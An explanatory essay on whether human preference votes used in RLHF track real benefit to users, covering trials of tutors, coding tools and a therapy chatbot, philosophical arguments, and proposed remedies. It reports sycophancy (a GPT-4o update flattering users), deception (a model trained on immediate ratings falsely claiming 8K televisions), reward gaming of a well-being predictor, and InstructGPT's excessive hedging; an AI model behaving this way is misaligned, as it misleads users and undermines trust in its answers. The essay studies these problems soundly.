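The researchers also tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then selected the best. Selecting from more answers did not much change the share of disempowering ones. So this reward model did not simply reproduce the preference that users' clicks suggest, but it did little to correct it. The result is approximate because the AI grader sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference.

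### Learning with and without limits

In education, researchers can compare how well an AI tool seems to work during practice with how much students learn from it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in maths classes. Some students practised with a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT, others used the same model with instructions designed to protect learning, and a control group had no AI.

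| Group | Score on practice problems, compared with no AI | Score on a later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 127% higher | About the same |

The researchers think that students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students relied on it to solve the problems and didn't learn the underlying concepts well enough for the exam. These students didn't notice that they had learned less, and those who used the version with safeguards thought they had done better in the exam than the control group, although they hadn't.

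Practice scores would still have ranked the two chatbots correctly, since students using the version with safeguards did better in both practice and the exam. The scores were misleading only in the comparison with having no AI. Votes between two AI answers cannot include that comparison, so a developer could use them to choose the better of two tutors without learning that students would do better studying alone.

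*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that students both preferred an AI tutor and learned more from it. In the experiment, 194 students in a Harvard physics course each learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a class where students solved problems together. The median learning gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain in class, though students typically spent less time learning with the tutor. They reported feeling more engaged and motivated with the tutor.

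The course staff designed this tutor to take students through a problem one step at a time, and gave it worked solutions to reduce its mistakes. It was therefore more like Bastani's chatbot with safeguards than like the ordinary one. The students took their tests soon after each lesson, so the results don't show how much they remembered by the end of the course. But the comparison was demanding, because students usually learn more in classes of this kind than from lectures.

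### Developers who felt faster

People may vote for an AI coding tool because they believe it saves time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested this belief in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, according to the main result, which Willison quotes. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The slowdown also surprised the researchers, according to Fortune.

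These developers could check whether their code worked, so hidden errors, the usual concern, don't explain their mistake. But they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, but no two tasks were alike. Writing less code by hand may also have made the work feel quicker than it was.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a larger experiment that began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Its results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and those were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were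 actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much. In *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, updated in October 2026, Dubach still judged that METR's later estimates couldn't reliably establish the current gain.

An outside analysis of the new data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated that AI made tasks 6 per cent faster overall, but 12 per cent faster where the developer had predicted a substantial saving. Developers may therefore have some idea of which tasks AI helps with, even if they misjudge how much time it saves. A vote only requires them to know which of two tools is better, so their votes could be useful evidence even when their time estimates are wrong.

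The developers who held back tasks also showed a strong preference for working with AI. They may have known that it made them faster, or they may have found the work more pleasant with it, which would be a benefit that METR did not set out to measure.

### A chatbot for therapy

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) tested the chatbot Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks, while the others stayed on a waiting list. Among Therabot users, symptoms fell on average by 51 per cent in people with depression and 31 per cent in people with anxiety. Both improvements were larger than on the waiting list. Users also liked the chatbot, and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

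A waiting list is a weak comparison. People on it know they are getting no treatment, while people with a new chatbot may improve partly because they expect to or because they have something to talk to. The trial can't separate these effects from those of Therabot's therapeutic method. Clinicians also helped write the conversations used to train Therabot, and staff monitored its messages, so the results don't apply to a general assistant used for therapy.

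Therabot helped people, while GPT-4o's advice in Luettgau's study brought no lasting gain. This may be because Therabot's users started with serious symptoms, and so had more room to improve, and because they spent about six hours with the chatbot instead of 20 minutes.

### When approval and benefit agreed

These studies used different models, users and comparisons, so comparing their results gives only weak evidence about what makes approval a good guide to benefit. Delay is probably one factor. Students who used the ordinary chatbot did worse on a later exam, and Claude's users regretted a message only after sending it. But Therabot's benefits also took weeks to appear, and people still liked it. Its users could notice from day to day whether they felt less depressed, whereas Bastani's students got no sign during practice that they were learning less.

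Approval is also a better guide to benefit when people can check an answer, provided they check the right thing. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but this doesn't show whether they would have finished sooner without AI. Users in Ibrahim's trial likewise couldn't tell that they would have been slightly happier with their friends if they had talked to a neutral AI.

Personal stakes seem to matter most when the pleasant answer differs from the useful one. People in a quarrel usually want to hear that they were right, and Cheng and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to answers that said so. Therabot's users had at least as much at stake, but they wanted relief from their symptoms, so they would naturally like a chatbot that provided it.

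Bastani's experiment gives the clearest evidence about any of these factors, because both chatbots used the same model and the researchers changed only how it was set up to teach. That change removed the loss in the exam. For Kestin's tutor and Therabot, too, experts decided in advance what would help people and built the system to provide it. Both cases show that people can like an AI that is good for them, but they don't show that a developer could have produced the same system by training a model on what people liked.

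## The case for relying on preferences anyway

Supporters of preference-based training can accept that people sometimes like an assistant that does them no good, and still argue that preferences are the best available evidence of what helps people. They can also argue that people are entitled to what they prefer, whether or not it helps them. Trials that measure benefit can test only the first argument.

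### What people know about their own lives

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else. Friedrich Hayek similarly argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that people on the spot hold much of the knowledge an economy depends on, such as which machine is standing idle this week, and that this knowledge changes too quickly for a central planner to collect.

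An AI developer is in much the same position as Hayek's planner, because it trains one model for a huge number of people it will never meet. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for two drafts of a letter about a broken boiler. The tenant knows whether this landlord responds better to firmness or to charm, and picks a draft accordingly. Instructions for annotators could not contain that fact, but the tenant can act on it without explaining it.

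But training doesn't preserve this knowledge very well. The tenant's vote for the charming letter makes the model slightly more likely to write charming letters to other landlords, including those who ignore them. Hayek objected to replacing many local decisions with a single central one, and fitting a reward model to pooled votes does something similar. The tenant's knowledge is more useful during the conversation, when the assistant can ask what the landlord is like. So the argument from self-knowledge supports building assistants that ask about people's circumstances more than it supports training them on votes.

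The assistant may also know more than the user about part of a request. For the furniture plan, that might include commercial rents, tax and the usual reasons small workshops close.

People can be right about which features they care about, such as a snack's taste or price, but wrong about which option provides them (Thoma, 2021, *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*). Thoma imagines a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over a mince pie in a cafeteria, unaware that it contains no meat. Self-knowledge is a good reason to trust that this customer wants something sweet and meatless, but not to trust their belief about what is in the pie.

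### The early record of RLHF

Defenders can also point to the results of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI made from GPT-3, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI trained the model on the examples, then used the rankings for RLHF. Training the largest version this way took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3 originally.

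The contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. Contractors who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT about as often, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, and the answers were also more accurate. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. It also produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, though it was no less biased on standard tests.

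The rankings don't account for all of InstructGPT's improvement, because it also learned from the contractors' example answers. Raters preferred it to a model trained only on those examples in 73 per cent of comparisons, which shows that the rankings made its answers much more popular. That figure doesn't measure how much the rankings improved accuracy.

OpenAI also did a lot to shape the votes. It chose contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told contractors to reward humility. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Raters in other datasets tended to reject expressions of doubt, so instructions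 may be able to reverse a bias as well as reduce one.

InstructGPT's record is therefore good evidence for using the votes of selected and instructed raters, especially on tasks where they can compare an answer with its source, but much weaker evidence for training on whatever users like. Ouyang and colleagues warn that OpenAI's customers may not be trying to serve their users' well-being. For example, a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible.

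*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF as still the dominant way to train language models on human judgements. Developers have had years to abandon it, so it probably improves something they measure. But they often measure approval and use, and OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o did well on both while flattering its users.

### Whether another standard would do better

If a developer stops relying on preferences, someone has to choose a replacement. Experts can be wrong, like the primary care doctors who mostly missed the serious errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Well-being questionnaires have their own biases. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* points out that people who rate their lives give too much weight to whatever has their attention at the time. Someone who has just discussed money with an assistant might report a different level of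 satisfaction from someone who has just discussed friends. Bernheim argues that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both raise serious conceptual difficulties.

Written principles depend on who writes them. *Whose Preferences?*, part of Stanford's teaching materials *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, describes a hypothetical AI that helps researchers review one another's papers. If it follows each reviewer's wishes, it will help a harsh reviewer be consistently harsh, perhaps mainly towards authors from certain institutions. If it nudges everyone towards the community's standards, it may impose the dominant group's style on reviewers who have good reasons to write differently.

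Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone affected by an AI system should negotiate the standards for its role. This gives the standards a better claim to legitimacy than if a company wrote them alone. They would still depend on the negotiators' preferences about rules, and on their fallible judgement. But people may judge rules better than they judge individual answers. Someone deciding whether assistants should flatter people in general isn't being flattered at the time, so present bias should matter less.

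The comparison with other standards is a good argument for keeping votes, but it gives little reason to rely on them alone, because measures with different errors can correct one another. In Bastani's experiment, for example, the exam revealed a loss that practice scores had hidden. Developers can also profit from errors in approval. If people like an assistant more than it deserves, they may use it more, which gives its developer less reason to look for the error.

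### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

A system that observed everything a person did still couldn't work out, from that behaviour alone, what the person really wanted and which choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person with two unknowns. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants. The planner, p, represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases. Together these produce the person's behaviour:

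π = p(R)

An observer sees only π. Any R at all can fit it, given a suitable p. A user who always picks answers like A might fit any of these descriptions:

| What the user wants | How the user chooses |
|---|---|
| Praise | Picks whatever best provides it |
| A secure income | Wants useful advice, but pleasant text distracts them |
| Nothing in particular | Picks such answers out of fixed habit |
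| To avoid praise | Always picks the answer they want least |

More observations won't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A helper that picks the wrong description may do great harm. Whatever the helper does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

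Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest description, would probably not pick out the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce a description. Reversing both the person's wants and their way of choosing adds almost nothing to the program, since it takes little more than two minus signs. The description based on habit is also about as short as possible, because it just lists the behaviour. A realistic account would probably be much longer, though the argument for this is informal and not part of the proof. It would have to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, for instance, thinking about an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine.

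RLHF avoids the problem by assuming that raters tend to choose what they value more. On that assumption, A's 73 votes out of 100 put its value 0.99 above B's. On the opposite assumption, the same votes would put A's value 0.99 below B's. Nobody believes that raters systematically choose what they value less, but the votes alone don't rule it out.

Defenders and critics of preference data both have to make assumptions about raters. A defender who says that votes reveal what people want assumes that people choose fairly well, while a critic who calls a vote for flattery a mistake assumes that the rater wants something else more. Asking the rater again a month later also requires assuming that the later answer is more trustworthy, and in the cold-water experiment the later judgement was the mistaken one.

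Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must already share many such assumptions. Hausman tries to state some of them in his conditions for trusting a preference. Nearly everyone would accept that the user doesn't want to lose their savings through an arithmetic error, but people agree much less about whether it is a mistake to want comfort more than advice.

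### Whose choice it is

The argument from authority is that people's preferences should be respected whether or not satisfying those preferences benefits them. As Thoma explains, someone can defer to people's choices out of respect for their autonomy, or to stay neutral between different ideas of a good life, while admitting that people may be wrong about what is good for them. On this view, if a trial found that flattery made people lonelier, that would be a reason to warn them about it, but would not by itself justify taking it away.

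The economist Robert Sugden has developed this position in detail. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), he starts from the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value, and does not assume that people's preferences are coherent. Under the opportunity criterion, it is in each person's interest to be able to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on when the time comes. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden takes the phrase "consumer sovereignty" almost literally, treating people's preferences as orders to be followed rather than reports for an observer to weigh.

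Sugden's ideal is a responsible agent, who regards all their future preferences as their own, even those they can't predict or wouldn't now choose. In the earlier example, a user with present bias asks for frank advice a week ahead but prefers praise when the answers arrive. A responsible agent would leave that choice to the later self. Sugden accepts that some people want outside limits on their future choices, for example to resist addictive products, but considers such cases exceptional. They may be more common with AI companions, since about a quarter of the participants in Kirk's trial came to want the AI more while liking it less. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the opportunity criterion a step in the right direction, but objects that it makes too little use of what psychologists have learned.

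An assistant doesn't have to praise a decision just because the user has authority over it. Mill argued that a passer-by may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the passer-by should warn him and let him decide. Answer B gives this kind of warning, and the user can read the figures and still quit the job. An assistant would show less respect for the user's authority if it refused to help with the resignation letter, or if it hid the costs to keep the user happy.

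A user's authority also doesn't extend to other people's conversations. When someone asks for encouragement and gets it, the assistant respects that person's choice. When a developer trains the next model on that person's thumbs-up, the effects reach people who made no such choice. If the 73 people who prefer answers like A outvote the 27 who prefer B, all 100 may end up with a model that gives A. By Sugden's criterion, it would be better to let each person choose between a frank assistant and an encouraging one. Consumer sovereignty is therefore a stronger argument for offering people a choice of assistants than for training one assistant on everyone's votes. (Some users may want the assistant to decide for them, and that can be a choice too.)

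### Whether annotators have any authority

Most annotators vote on answers meant for someone else. Coyne describes three roles their votes might have and argues that developers often confuse them. The roles differ most when a developer disagrees with a vote.

| Role of the annotator | What a vote for A provides | What a developer who favours B should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer | A prediction of what the developer would choose | Overrule the vote |
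| Source of evidence | A reason to believe that A is better | Weigh the vote against other evidence |
| Authority | A reason to provide A, whichever answer is better | Normally accept the vote |

Coyne finds it implausible that a single annotator has any authority just by being hired. A group might have some, like a small legislature, if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer had agreed to be bound by its decisions. The developer's control over the process doesn't necessarily rule this out, since governments also set up independent agencies and let them make their own decisions.

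OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT were very different from a legislature, because they were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia and OpenAI had screened them for agreement with its researchers. In Coyne's terms, such screening treats annotators as extensions of the developer. Ouyang and colleagues say they don't claim that their contractors, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences. Contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The disagreement is probably error if annotators are there to apply the developer's standard, but if they represent the public, much of it is information the developer should want.

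A representative panel could have a reasonable claim to decide questions that affect everyone, such as whether assistants should help people write insults, but a much weaker claim to decide what one user should hear about a furniture business. *Whose Preferences?* borrows Amartya Sen's distinction between preferences about one's own affairs and "nosy" preferences about other people's. An annotator's opinion about which advice a stranger should receive is close to a nosy preference. Someone who defends preference data on anti-paternalist grounds can't easily defend letting a panel of strangers decide what is best for the user. Developers therefore have to justify using annotators' votes either as evidence or as applications of a standard they can defend.

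### Excluding choices made in error

Many economists hope to respect people's choices while correcting their mistakes, an approach called preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argue that there is often no true preference to recover.

One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, while others were given a mug and said what they would sell it for. Choosers typically valued the mug at $3.12 and sellers at $7.12, although both groups could leave with either a mug or money. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is the mistake. By contrast, someone who overpays for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing has clearly made a mistake.

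Preference data contains both kinds of case. A vote for a program with an unnoticed bug is like overpaying for electricity. A vote that depends on whether the rater happened to notice kindness or candour is more like the price of the mug. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. If neither food is better by Joe's own standards, SuperReasoner might choose the same way without making an error. *The econ within or the econ above*, which defends purification, replies that the idea doesn't need a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person if we understand rationality as a matter of structure and not of how people reason.

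Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid searching for hidden preferences. They leave two options unranked when a person's choices between them conflict, unless they can exclude some of those choices because the person misunderstood the options. In their example, American visitors to Britain look only to the left before stepping into the road, but this doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car.

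Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from outside the choices, such as a simple test of what the person knew. A developer could ask the 100 raters whether answer A included the cost of renting a workshop. Suppose 50 of the 73 who chose A wrongly say yes, as do 5 of the 27 who chose B. Without their votes, A's lead shrinks to 23 against 22. But the remaining raters may be more careful in general and have different tastes from those removed. Bernheim and Rangel also define a mistake as a choice that the same person's sound choices contradict, so the developer would need to explain the missing costs and ask the same raters again. OpenAI's InstructGPT data could rarely have provided this evidence, because most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor.

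It is also hard to say which misunderstandings count. A user who knows that answer A is flattery and enjoys it has understood the options, so the vote is valid. A user who takes the flattery for an objective assessment, as many participants did in Cheng's experiments, has misunderstood them but casts the same vote. In Bernheim's later version of the theory, as Thoma describes it, a mistake has to conflict with information available to the person at the time, so ignorance of the future doesn't qualify. Nobody has next year's sales figures when voting, so a user who hopes for the best may have made no mistake. Excluding mistakes therefore leaves much of the gap between momentary and considered preferences in place.

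Present bias is another case that the method can't settle. Some people would discard the choice the user makes while reading, because they see it as a lapse of self-control. Others would discard the one made a week ahead, because it is easy to undervalue a pleasure from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel considered asking people which of their own choices should count, but the answer is another choice made at a particular time, usually in advance, like the week-ahead choice already in dispute. Bernheim and Rangel leave the options unranked.

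Whoever decides on the exclusions therefore has a good deal of power. A developer could discard votes for answers it dislikes and still claim to respect people's choices. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that anyone who doubts an exclusion should repeat the analysis with the disputed choices included, but outsiders can't do that while companies keep their preference data private. Thoma would require clear evidence before overriding any choice. Thoma also asks why someone who defers to people's mistaken ideas of what is good for them should not defer to their mistakes about how to get it. That question is serious for choices people make for themselves, but it matters less for annotators' votes, because a developer who discards a stranger's misinformed opinion about the furniture plan takes no decision away from the user.

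## Ways to bring training closer to benefit

Developers can change when they ask for a judgement, what help the rater gets, which standard the rater applies, and what else they measure. These changes address different reasons that votes diverge from benefit, so one that works for hidden errors may do nothing about raters' taste for flattery.

### Asking after the consequences

Someone who has just read an answer has to guess how acting on it will turn out, and the answer can bias that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the consequences first. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could expose people to harm, so a language model simulates them. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has four steps:

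1. The assistant advises a user.
2. The user acts on the advice, for example by buying one of three televisions or none.
3. A second language model, the world model, simulates what happens next without seeing what the assistant said.
4. The rater, who now knows the outcome, chooses which of two assistants served the user better. Training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

If an assistant exaggerates a television's resolution, the buyer's hopes may rise, but the world model's output about the television stays the same, so the assistant gets no reward for exaggerating.

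In the main tests, language models played the customers and the raters. The assistant could see each product's features, while customers had to ask about them. A customer scored −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction, but the average score fell below zero. One model trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and the score.

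Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of the trained assistants.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the usual ratings would have seen almost no difference, and might have picked the worse assistant.

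These people tested the assistants, but AI raters supplied the training feedback. The researchers also told shoppers what they needed, and it is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution. For the furniture plan, the world model would have to simulate a year of rent, orders and strain at home. If it predicted the losses correctly, raters would probably switch from answer A, which praised the plan, to answer B, which showed the costs. If it had been trained on too many success stories about small workshops, raters would see a thriving business and reward A. Keeping the world model separate removes the incentive to deceive, but the world model's own mistakes still enter the training data. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may fail when effects take a long time to unfold.

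Real delayed feedback avoids simulation but is hard to collect. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again when they open an email that seems to concern the same matter. Over two weeks, the extension recorded 182 conversations by eight people, who rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Participants changed their trust rating 40 times, lowering it 32 times. One had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, and a colleague replied that the policy had been repealed.

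The fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five kinds of rating. Even if nothing had changed, five independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 23 per cent of the time. Two days is also far too soon to judge a furniture business. The researchers can't rule out hindsight bias either, and one participant said that the repeated questions had made them more critical of the chatbot.

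Even a good follow-up doesn't show which answer caused an outcome. Denton, Davani and colleagues point out in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that AI is one of many influences on its users' lives. The user with the furniture plan may also have consulted a partner and an accountant. A developer could solve this by randomly assigning users to get answers like A or answers like B. But if 30 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other later had regrets, a standard trial would need about 1,250 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trial would compare only two styles of answer, whereas training needs feedback on many thousands of individual answers.

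### Helping raters find faults

A note pointing out the missing workshop rent in answer A would be enough to help a rater who overlooked it, without any knowledge of later outcomes. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained a language model to critique the errors in an answer, given the question and the answer. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

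To train a critic called CriticGPT, researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew what was wrong with it, they could tell which critiques had found the bug. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. When the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than inserted, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. This figure measures preference, so the count of inserted bugs caught is stronger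 evidence.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who started from its draft and could delete its comments wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone, and their critiques included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's.

False alarms from AI critics matter more as assistants improve. In *ACT as Human* (2025), where AI critics checked labels on images and other data, false alarms made up roughly 5 to 15 per cent of each dataset. Suppose a critic catches 80 per cent of faulty answers and wrongly flags 15 per cent of sound ones. If 20 answers in 100 are faulty, it raises 16 correct alarms and 12 false ones. If the assistant improves until only 5 are faulty, the same critic raises 4 correct alarms and about 14 false ones. Raters may then reasonably start to ignore it.

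Raters therefore have to check the critic, and they do this imperfectly. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. Education experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. They also seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21 per cent where the AI was wrong, barely more than the 17 per cent where it was right.

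A critic can mislead without saying anything false. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) describes a study in which AI reviewers of scientific papers noticed problems that human reviewers had missed, but overemphasized minor points and tended to raise the same issues as one another. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) adds that a detailed critique can influence which issues human readers focus on. If a critic lists six small faults in answer B and overlooks the missing rent in answer A, the rater may judge less accurately than without the critic.

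One way to screen critiques is to test whether they help a model improve its answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model revises its answer in response to each critique. The critique enters the training data only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a relevance check. This works for questions with known answers. For the furniture plan, it could screen comments on the arithmetic, but not comments on whether the user should value independence over a steady salary.

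Jain and colleagues tried dividing fact-checking between people and AI. Their AI system was more accurate than online workers overall. But on the 280 sentences (of 1,918) where it was least confident, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the workers' majority view. Leaving those sentences to the workers raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent. Accuracy reached 91.3 per cent when the workers could also see search results and quotations that the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. Showing the verdict as well led workers to rely on it too much. As workers improved with practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping, so developers would have to keep retesting the arrangement.

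Critiques help raters judge whether an answer gives them what they want, but don't change what raters want. A rater who likes encouragement can read in a critique that answer A omits the rent and still vote for A.

### Judging answers by a role

A developer can instead ask raters whether an assistant meets standards suited to its role, which is how Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge one. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the person wants or pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It puts the person's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and it respects other people's interests.

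The training method could stay much the same, because annotators already judge answers by narrow standards such as following instructions. The developer would replace these with standards that the people affected had agreed on for the role. For the furniture plan, an annotator would ask whether a good adviser would leave out the rent, and almost anyone would say no. It is less clear whether a good adviser would mention the rent before or after congratulating the user. Role-based standards also rely on annotators to apply them honestly, and a friendly answer may still seem more competent to an annotator than it is.

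A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the person they serve. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives two reasons for this duty. The person served depends on someone with more knowledge or power, and no contract can specify in advance everything the fiduciary should do. Both reasons also apply when someone asks an AI about quitting a job, and few people read the terms they agree to when they sign up.

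Benthall and Shekman set out a procedure for designers:

1. Establish the setting in which the system works and the rules that apply there.
2. Identify the principals.
3. Assess their best interests, and combine these if there are several principals.
4. Make the system loyal to those interests, ahead of its operator's.
5. Make it careful, by the standards of competent practice in that setting.

A duty of loyalty would prohibit a company from training its assistant to praise the furniture plan in order to bring users back. Under a duty of care, the assistant would have to check the plan's costs as a competent business adviser would. A court could review the assistant's conduct afterwards, which would give the company a reason to care about outcomes that no rater saw.

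The third step is the weak point. Trustees who invest money can follow the prudent investor rule, which draws on an established theory of how to balance risk and return. There is no comparable rule for deciding how much income a person should give up for work they love. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a system might learn a model of its principals' interests from data, but a model learned from votes would have all the problems described earlier. They also say it is unsettled how fiduciary law applies to AI.

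Developers can also write the standard themselves, as Anthropic did in Claude's constitution and OpenAI did in its Model Spec. A written standard can require candour even where most raters prefer praise. In the original version of constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers train it on the revisions. They then train the reward model on AI feedback based on the same principles instead of on human votes.

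This assumes that the judging model understands the principles and that their wording gives the right guidance. A principle of considering the user's long-term interests rules out hiding the costs, but it doesn't settle how hard to argue against quitting. Wording can also backfire. When Meta's researchers told AI judges to value supportiveness and empathy, the model they were training agreed inappropriately more often. Denton and colleagues note that methods of this kind still generally judge answers separately, so they can miss harm that builds up over months. For example, an assistant might follow the principles in every conversation while becoming the only place where the user discusses the business.

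### Following up on how people fare

To catch gradual harm, a developer has to measure what happens to people. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Companies would keep ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising.

One proposal is a mode in which users choose the assistant's role. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters. Days or weeks later, users who consented would answer questions about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. Companies would use these answers only for testing until research confirmed that they measure what they should, and would then train on them.

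Anderson and colleagues describe three sources of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is to score each message for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as separating sympathy from agreement. The second is to use a model that predicts, from part of a conversation, how the user will eventually fare. The third is to wait, then compare whole conversations by their results.

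A prediction can provide early feedback without replacing the result, through a technique called potential-based shaping. Each message earns the change in the prediction that it causes:

reward for a message = Φ(after) − Φ(before)

where Φ is the predicted chance that the user will have no regrets. Suppose Φ starts at 0.5, falls to 0.4 after the assistant praises the furniture plan, and rises to 0.7 after it works through the costs. The two messages earn −0.1 and +0.3. If the user later reports no regrets, which is worth 1, the final payment is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The rewards add up to 0.5, which is the result minus the starting prediction. A message that pushed the prediction up to 0.9 without helping the user would gain 0.2 at once and lose it at the end.

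This protection depends on the developer collecting the result. If the developer rewards the prediction itself and never follows up, the assistant can gain by writing whatever the predictor rates highly. As Anderson and colleagues say, shaping helps work out which message deserves credit, but somebody still has to specify the goal.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) suggests a related approach, in which developers detect signs of harm, such as loss of skill, in users' messages and turn them into limits or rewards for training. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained in any of these ways leaves people better off. Anderson argues for building such a mode but doesn't report a test of one.

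### Limits on changing what people want

Follow-up questions are also flawed, because an assistant can change the person who answers them. After months of praise, the user with the furniture plan may come to care more about being an entrepreneur than about money, and may sincerely report no regrets while broke. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should assume that AI alters a person's preferences, and should limit how it does so. They propose five constraints on the pursuit of a person's well-being.

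| Constraint | What it requires | With the furniture plan |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system causes little lasting conflict among a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values | The assistant doesn't feed the wish for praise at the expense of the wish to support a family |
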